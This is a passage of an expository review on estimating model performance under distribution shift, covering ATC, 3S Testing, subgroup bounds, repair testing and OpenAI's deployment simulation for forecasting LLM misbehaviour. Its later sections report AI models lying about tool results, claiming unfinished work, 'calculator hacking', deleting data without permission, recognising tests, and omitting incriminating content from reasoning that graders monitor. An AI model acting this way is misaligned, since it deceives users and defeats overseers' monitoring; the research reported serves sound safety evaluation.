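An assumption can make the problem solvable, but a team has to choose the right one. Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses an infection whenever a patient has a fever. In the old data, half the patients were infected, and 90% of the infected and 20% of the others had a fever. So 55% of all patients had a fever, and the model misdiagnosed 15% of them all. This year only 27% have a fever. The invented figures below show two possible explanations.

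| | Infections have become rarer | Many patients with a fever now go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | Label shift | Covariate shift |
| Patients with a fever | 27% | 27% |
| Infected, among those with a fever | 33% | 82% |
| Infected, among those without | 1% | 11% |
| Model's failure rate | 19% | 13% |

The fever records fit both explanations, but the model has become worse under one and better under the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, where the two assumptions lead to different failure rates for every classifier. A method that is right under covariate shift is therefore wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

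Researchers have also proposed weaker assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes one called sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features may change together as long as the remaining features keep the same relation to both. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that a team can estimate performance under this assumption without new labels.

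Covariate shift is a safer assumption for the car maker than for the lender. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that people label images consistently, so changes in computer vision are mostly changes in the inputs. In tabular data, the relation between inputs and answers often changes because the tables leave out variables that affect the answers. A photograph of a pedestrian usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a loan application doesn't show whether the applicant's employer is about to close.

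### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Despite the impossibility result, a team with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can often make a useful estimate. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Let s(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to x. ATC chooses a threshold t on old labelled data so that

share of old inputs with s(x) < t = old failure rate,

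and then uses the share of new inputs with s(x) < t as the estimate of the new failure rate. If the detector got 14 of 1,000 old photographs wrong, for instance, the maker sets t so that 14 of them fall below it. If 60 of 1,000 new photographs then fall below t, the estimate is 6%.

In experiments on image and text datasets, with shifts ranging from added noise to new subgroups, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that the right threshold for the new data may differ from the old one and that ATC must fail on some shifts. With the new camera, ATC's estimate would fall if the unfamiliar colours made the detector less confident, but not if the detector became confidently wrong. In the loan example, ATC would give the same estimate with or without a recession.

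A model's confidence depends on the old data it was trained on, so *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds an outside foundation model. Its method, FRAP, combines the two models' predictions according to their confidence and measures how closely the model under test agrees with the combination. FRAP improved on earlier methods across a range of datasets. A large general-purpose model may well recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar photograph, but it has no special knowledge of how a recession will affect a lender's borrowers.

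Old labels can be incomplete as well as out of date. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its labelled records leave out the people it turned down. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a model's expected loss in a new setting when the mix of inputs has changed and past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. They assume those decisions depended only on features in the data. On eICU, a database of electronic health records, their estimates followed the true loss more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

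### Simulating a named shift

Before release, a team may have no inputs from the new setting at all. It can still name a change, such as an older population, and generate test data to match. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, do this for tabular data with a method called 3S Testing. The team:

1. trains a generative model on the real, labelled test set;
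2. picks the variables that will change, such as age, and gives them a new distribution;
3. draws values from that distribution and has the generative model fill in the rest of each record, including the right answer;
4. runs the model under test on the generated records and measures its accuracy;
5. repeats this for larger and smaller changes.

If c stands for the variables that change and r for all the others, the generated records follow

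p_new(c, r) = p_new(c) · p_old(r | c).

The method's main assumption is that the second factor does not change, so people of a given age, for example, are otherwise the same as before. If c includes all the inputs and r is the right answer, the change is called covariate shift, and if c is the right answer, it is called label shift. Van Breugel and colleagues say the method does not cover concept shift.

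Reweighting the real records relies on the same assumption, so a generative model is worth using instead only if it gives more stable estimates. One test set of census records included only two Black people aged 65 to 80. If the population became older, reweighting would make the performance estimate depend heavily on those two people. A generative model learns how the variables are related across the whole test set and can then produce more records like the rare ones. These records add no new information, but estimates based on them can vary less than estimates based on a handful of real people. For groups defined by two features, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test set. An appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* reports that the largest errors for subgroups were also smaller with synthetic data.

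The researchers then shifted one feature at a time by varying amounts and compared each accuracy estimate with the result on a much larger set of real data. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. Rejection sampling keeps only some of the real records so that the remaining mix matches the shift.

| Dataset | 3S Testing | Mean shift applied to real records | Rejection sampling of real records |
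|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

3S Testing was the most accurate on average for every dataset, although for large downward shifts on SEER its error was 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the mean shift. The experiment changed one feature and kept the other relations fixed, so the method's assumption was true by design.

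A harder test used two sets of cancer records with the same features, SEER from the United States and CUTRACT from the United Kingdom. The researchers trained seven models on American patients and estimated their accuracy on British ones. They gave 3S Testing only the British distributions of a few features, such as age. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 points for using accuracy on American patients as the estimate and 18.0 points for rejection sampling. Its estimates also ranked the models correctly, and they improved as the researchers supplied the British distributions of more features.

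ATC was off by 24.9 points, even though it had every British patient's unlabelled record. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that such methods depend on predicted probabilities, which may not work well for the non-neural models common with tabular data. An estimator that does well on images may not do well on medical records.

The British result is strong evidence that the approach can work across a real change. It also shows that patients with the same known features were similar enough in the two countries. The researchers could confirm this only because they had British outcomes. A team without outcomes from its new market would have to assume it.

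3S Testing provides a margin of error by training several generative models, making an estimate with each, and reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. With five or ten models, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the real data and contained the true value more often. They account for errors in the generative models but not for errors in the assumption about what stays fixed. All the models share that assumption, so when it fails, their estimates can be close together and still wrong. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the assumption needs particular care when the shift is large, but add that the estimates may still show which scenarios are worse even if the absolute figures are wrong.

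In later work, Cheng and colleagues extend the idea by treating a simulated shift as a map T that turns each old record into a new one. For example, a planner studying higher demand adds a fixed amount to every past demand figure. A program that adds fog to photographs is another such map. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reviews the use of synthetic images to vary light, weather, blur or background one at a time, and reports that simulated environments reproduce many of the performance trends seen in real-world tests. A match in trends supports conclusions such as "dense fog is worse than light fog", but the maker would need to check the simulator against real photographs before relying on the 40% figure itself.

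### Bounding the worst subgroup

A team that can't name the coming change may be able to limit its size instead. Suppose a model fails on a share e of the old population, and the future population will be some subgroup that makes up at least a share a of it. In the worst case, all the old failures fall in that subgroup. Its failure rate is then at most

min(1, e/a).

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, when each failure counts as a loss of 1 and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the average loss on the worst share *a* of the data equals the overall failure rate divided by *a*, capped at 1. For example, a model with 90% accuracy has a failure rate of 100% on its worst 10% of the data.

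The pedestrian detector currently fails on 1.39% of images, so any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of current use has a failure rate of at most 13.9%. The overall rate sets no useful limit for a subgroup as small as 1% of use, because the detector could fail on every image in it.

The same bound applies when the mix of conditions changes, provided that no kind of case becomes more than 1/a times as common as before. If fog rises from 1% to 10% of use, it becomes ten times as common, so a is 0.1 and the limit is again 13.9%. The actual failure rate is 4.9%, but the limit would hold for any tenfold increase, including in conditions the maker has never thought of as separate. The bound can also be combined with the result of a representative test: after 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% overall and about 1% for any subgroup that makes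 up at least a tenth of use.

The bound also covers some concept shifts if a "case" means an input together with its right answer. In the loan example, the recession raised the number of defaults among people the model had expected to repay from 40 to 160. No other combination of prediction and outcome grew by as large a factor. If the mix within each combination stays the same, the bound is 4 × 12% = 48%, above the actual failure rate of 20%. But the lender would have to know in advance that no kind of case would become more than four times as common, and unlabelled applications don't show that.

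The bound also does not cover anything absent from the old data. Photographs from the new camera are not a subgroup of those from the old one, so the bound does not limit their failure rate.

For ordinary classifiers, the bound adds no information beyond the model's average failure rate. As Zhai and colleagues point out, the model with the lowest average failure rate also has the lowest worst-subgroup rate. Models that answer partly at random are an exception. For example, a system might pick one of five models at random for each input. If each model is 90% accurate and no two are wrong on the same input, the system's failure rate on the worst 10% of inputs is only 20%.

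The bound is often loose because the subgroup can consist of exactly the cases on which the model fails. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers only subgroups defined by variables that the team selects. If the maker selects weather, the worst tenth of use contains all the foggy images (1% of use) and clear images for the other 9%. Its failure rate is (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.01) / 0.10, or 4.9%, far below the bound of 13.9%. However, this tighter figure no longer covers a shift towards, say, pedestrians in dark clothing.

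The method can also start with a tolerated failure rate and find the smallest subgroup size for which the team can guarantee it. If the team tolerates a 5% failure rate, the detector passes for every mix of weather that makes up at least 9.75% of current use. The team doesn't have to list vulnerable groups beforehand, which is difficult when a model performs poorly on a combination of traits, such as age and ethnicity.

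### Reproducing an observed shift

After release, the team can see which inputs have changed, even if their labels come later. It can then try to reproduce the change in old data, whose labels it already has. Leest and colleagues show how much this depends on finding the cause of the change. In their music-service example, recorded activity falls either because behaviour has changed or because a database join has failed. They compared two methods against the assumption that nothing had changed.

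Importance weighting gives more weight to old subscribers with low activity, which is right if people really listen less. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one, keeping the total difference between paired records as small as possible, and copies the old label. This is right if the recorded features have changed but the subscribers' decisions have not. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also uses optimal transport to estimate labels, then identifies which features account for the expected change in performance.

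The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 simulated draws.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

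Leest and colleagues' own method reproduces both kinds of change. It relies on records that data pipelines often keep anyway, such as whether a join succeeded or when the system last updated a figure. The team:

1. uses these records to find out which faults have occurred and how often;
2. introduces the same faults at the same rate into old labelled data (if age is missing from 60% of new records and the pipeline fills in 33, the team does the same to a random 60% of the old ones);
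3. weights the old records so that the features the faults have not affected match the new mix;
4. runs the model on the altered records and scores it against the old labels, using the weights.

The altered records are generated tests, but the alterations come from what has happened in use instead of from a search for failures.

The researchers tested the method on loan defaults, taxi-like trip durations, subscription cancellations and TableShift, a collection of twelve public datasets. They used data with real differences between groups or periods and added simulated faults, including missing values, late updates and changed units. The combined method had the lowest error in 27 of 30 combinations of data source, type of fault and performance measure. For subscriptions with missing data, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance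 weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Its F1 estimates had a larger error of 6.8 points.

In these experiments, the researchers specified which faults had occurred, which a real team might not know. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unspecified, the method's error grew with the number left out. With at least one fault specified, the method still beat importance weighting for every data source and measure. The researchers did not test what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault, and they have not yet tried the method on real incidents.

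The method can also estimate how much fixing a particular fault would improve the model. In a simulated twelve-week run of the subscription model, the join to users' profiles failed for many records in week 6, but fixing it would have improved the model only a little. Correcting the payment categories would have improved it most. In week 9, the method correctly identified a mix-up of currency units as the most valuable fault to fix, whereas a version that ignored changes in the population predicted that fixing it would make the model slightly worse. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) make a similar point about decisions in general in *Deciding When to Decide*. If calls to the police grow equally in every area, the best boundary between two police districts stays the same even though the data have clearly changed.

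In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the method missed it. The fall was present in the real data before the researchers added any faults, and it came as the share of subscribers who left almost doubled within a week. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause, but recreating the known faults and the visible population changes in old labelled data did not reproduce its effect.

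New labels would have revealed the fall, but they took 37 days to arrive. The car maker, by contrast, can take photographs with the new camera and pay people to label them before any customer uses it. If the maker can afford only a few labels, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and labelling those it most confidently identifies as new. Poor accuracy on these photographs would be a sign that the change is harmful. To estimate how often the detector will fail with the new camera, the maker would need to label a random sample instead.

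## How well do replayed real inputs predict behaviour after release?

The car maker had to take its own photographs because nobody had used the new camera yet. But a company that replaces one chatbot model with another already has real inputs, because customers are sending messages to the old model. It can give those messages to the new model before release and count the bad replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, call this approach **deployment simulation**. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they compared its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

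### The five steps

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest. The researchers call the part they keep a prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team is not yet tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
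5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

If the grader flags 40 of 100,000 replayed replies for harassment and later flags 50 of 100,000 replies after release, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 50/40, or 1.25. The researchers divide the larger rate by the smaller, so an estimate half the true rate and one twice the true rate both have an error of 2.

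The prefixes are a representative sample of how people used the old model, so the forecast needs no importance weighting. The forecast relies on people using the new model in much the same way.

### What the study compared

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering three model changes across four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

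For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI forbids or treats as sensitive, such as hate and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine included cases where the model invented tool results or claimed to have finished work it had not done.

Deployment simulation had two rivals. One was a set of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in launch decisions. This is a failure-seeking suite, and its failure share is far from the rate in use. GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the difficult prompts for harassment, but the grader flagged only 0.07% of its replies in use, a difference of more than 400-fold. To turn such results into forecasts, the researchers took the failure share x and the rate in use q for three earlier models and fitted a line for each category:

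log q = α · log x + β.

Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the difficult prompts covered only nine categories. The other competing method predicted that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The researchers could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, one for each of nine categories under three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

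Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to any of those prompts, so the results predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Without these ties, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of ten cases. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of about a third but the rate rose by two thirds.

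In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, little better than chance. Some of these changes were tiny, so the errors matter less.

Before release, however, a team doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how often a forecast of a large change is right. This can be calculated from the published rates. The simulation predicted a change of about 1.5-fold or more in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in ten. Both errors were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that graphic violence and help with violent wrongdoing would become less common, but graphic violence hardly changed and help with violent wrongdoing became more common.

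### Forecasting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold for its forecasts. Across all 20 categories and three changes of model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates after release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so repeating the old rates would probably also produce a high correlation.

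The comparison with unchanged rates is therefore a harder test, and the researchers registered it in advance for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the later count. If the grader flagged K of N real replies, the score was

L = −(1/N) · [K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)],

and lower was better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement. The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

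The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Rate in use | Simulation | Unchanged rate | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
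| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while leaving out lying about tools would have made its average much worse. Twenty categories from one release are too few to show which method is better overall.

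Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better where rates had changed. It had a smaller error than the unchanged-rate forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. They attribute this partly to a constant bias in the simulation, which matters most when rates change little. The comparison also favours the simulation, because an unchanged-rate forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories.

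The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a team that trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

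### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. After release, the researchers could separate these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) its rate in use. Then

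r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The ratio r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) measures the effect of using old prefixes, since only the prefixes differ. The ratio r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) measures flaws in the replay, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two effects can cancel. If old prefixes double a rate and the replay halves it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

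Flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay software generated replies differently from the software serving real users, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier for a company than predicting what its users will do. But the small effect of old prefixes was measured across only one model change, between two similar models about three months apart.

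Neither ratio reveals mistakes by the grader. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast and measured rates can agree even though the true rate is twice as high.

Sessions are harder to replay faithfully when the model uses tools. A coding assistant may read files, change them and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judging model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated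 session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where random guessing would give 50%.

### When the forecasts were made, and by whom

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts.

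After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the unchanged-rate forecast look worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts. Each correction helped the rival method.

| Stage | Categories won against unchanged rates | Categories won against difficult prompts |
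|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| After release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either rival. The final result against difficult prompts falls just below the usual threshold, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

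OpenAI developed the method, ran the models, supplied the grader and held the private conversation data. The advance registration and the detailed account of the mistakes make the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat it on the same data. Short accounts have been more favourable than the paper. The summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on the LessWrong forum gives the 12-in-13 result as 92% and presents it as part of the GPT-5.4 study, although that figure pools three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the result was four out of four, compared with two out of four for the difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% but omits the comparison with unchanged rates.

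No independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related practice at Nubank, a digital bank, which runs its customer-service assistants through simulated conversations before customers use them. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses the simulations to improve its assistants but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

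OpenAI's later releases provide little further checking of the method. OpenAI called it experimental in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, and acknowledged that its biases were sometimes significant. Three months later, OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. The fifth step therefore failed for GPT-5.5, the first model after the four in the study.

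For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI replayed the same ChatGPT conversations with the new and old models and compared the results, which cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. A separate simulation of employees' coding work predicted that Sol would more often take serious actions the user had not wanted, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

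### Models that recognise tests

The formula for the failure rate in use assumes that a model responds to an input the same way in a test as in use. But a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call **evaluation awareness**. This can make a test misleading even when it has the right mix of inputs.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

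| Source of the transcripts | Recognised as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

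For each conventional test, the model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as coming from a test. It could often tell from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every AIME transcript as a test but rarely reasoned about grading while solving the problems. Measures based on reasoning also miss anything the model does not write down.

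OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

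Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that Astra's reasoning mentions tests much more often than Sol's did. According to the site, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less useful. Replayed conversations seemed natural to GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Public conversations as a substitute

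Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users received free access in return for agreeing to the public release of their anonymised conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

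Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Misalignment rates on WildChat conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in real use. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not show it. Outside testers can therefore use old conversations to find faults specific to a new model.

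Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in its mostly short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. That figure must be calculated differently from their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, because those eight include the six. The six were also significantly harder to forecast according to a separate statistical score.

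They then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that this judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could share the bias.

### Rare failures and new abilities

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method is another option. Both methods still need prefixes that can trigger the failure.

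Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more evidence than measuring a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the audit could reliably find behaviours that occur at least about 2.9 times per 100,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

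Old conversations also show only what people asked of the old model. If a new model can book travel, few of the old conversations will include a request to do so. Each replay tests only one new reply, which follows earlier replies from the old model, so it can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a whole conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the researchers say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

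A limited trial can provide some of the missing inputs. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. Such partners can try new abilities that do not appear in old conversations, but they are not a random sample of future users.

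## What do the tests show after the model has been repaired?

A team that finds serious failures usually repairs the model before releasing it. If generated tests show that the pedestrian detector fails in fog, the car maker will probably retrain it on the foggy test images and release the new version. The earlier results then describe a detector that no customer will use. Rerunning the same tests doesn't reliably show whether the repair worked, because the new detector was trained on those images and may pass only because it has memorized them.

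### Judging tests by what remains after repair

Frankl and colleagues compare testing methods by the failure rate that remains once developers have fixed every fault the tests revealed. Suppose fault i causes failures on a share qᵢ of inputs in use, and each test has a chance dᵢ of revealing it. The fault escapes T independent tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T, so the expected failure rate after repair is

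E(θ) = Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)^T, summed over all faults.

With representative tests, dᵢ equals qᵢ because each test is drawn at random from use. A search makes some faults easier to find and may make others harder.

Take a model with two faults. Fault A causes failures on 1% of inputs in use and fault B on 0.001%. A hundred representative tests find A with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and almost never find B. The expected failure rate after repair is then

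0.01 × 0.366 + 0.00001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37%.

The table compares this with two searches that always find B.

| | Representative tests | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding A | 63% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of finding B | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Faults found, on average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Expected failure rate after repair | 0.37% | 0.80% | 0.10% |

The first search finds about twice as many faults as the representative tests but leaves more than twice the failure rate, because it usually misses A. The second search leaves the lowest failure rate of the three methods, and a team would need about 230 representative tests to match it. The remaining failure rate in this example depends mostly on how often each method finds A, because fixing B lowers the rate by only a thousandth as much as fixing A.

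Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for cases where debugging seems to go well but hardly improves the program. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply the same argument to neural networks. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use.

Once A is gone, however, a hundred representative tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding B, so a search is the only realistic way to improve the model further. Even a successful search can't show how reliable the model has become.

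The better method can also depend on how many tests are run. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large fault and 19 small ones, and the search is good at finding only the large one. After 400 tests, the search leaves an expected failure rate of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for representative testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.07% with representative testing and 0.19% with the search.

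These figures are averages, which can hide the result a team cares about. In the two-fault example, the repaired model's failure rate is about 0.001% if the representative tests found A and about 1% if they didn't, but never the average of 0.37%. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) therefore studies the whole range of outcomes. It describes two hypothetical methods, one leaving an average failure rate of 1% and the other 1.5%. The first leaves 4% of programs with a rate above 2.5%, and the second leaves fewer than 0.1% above it. A team that can't accept a rate above 2.5% may prefer the second method despite its worse average.

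### Why retraining is not a clean repair

Frankl and colleagues assume in their model that each repair removes one whole fault and causes no new failures. They concede that this is a simplification even for ordinary programs. This assumption suits machine learning much less well, because retraining can change many of a network's weights at once, including weights that affect inputs unrelated to the fault.

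Suppose retraining lowers the detector's failure rate in fog from 40% to 10% but raises it in clear weather from 1% to 1.5%. On a new suite of 900 foggy images and 100 clear ones, the share of failures would fall from about 36% to 9%. With fog at 1% of use, the failure rate in use would be

0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.015 = 0.0159, or 1.59%,

up from 1.39% before the repair. The new suite would show a large improvement in a detector that had become worse for its customers. Any clear-weather failure rate above about 1.3% would cancel the whole gain in fog.

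You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, use the term "regression faults" for mistakes that the old model did not make. If retraining corrects a share r of the old failures and breaks a share b of the inputs that the old model handled correctly, the new failure rate is

θ_new = θ_old · (1 − r) + (1 − θ_old) · b.

For a model that is already accurate, b applies to far more inputs than r does. If retraining corrected all of the detector's old failures but made it fail on 1.5% of the images it used to get right, the detector would fail more often than before. New mistakes can also do more harm than old ones. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors who are used to an earlier diagnostic model don't know the new model's mistakes and may rely on their past experience with the old one.

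A study by You and colleagues compared 16 repair methods. Methods that retrain the whole model corrected errors more effectively than those that adjust selected layers or neurons, and repairs worked less well on larger, more complex models. No method gave the best repairs while also raising accuracy and preserving the model's other properties, such as fairness between groups and resistance to small disturbances. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that earlier studies had reduced regressions but not reported a repair that caused none.

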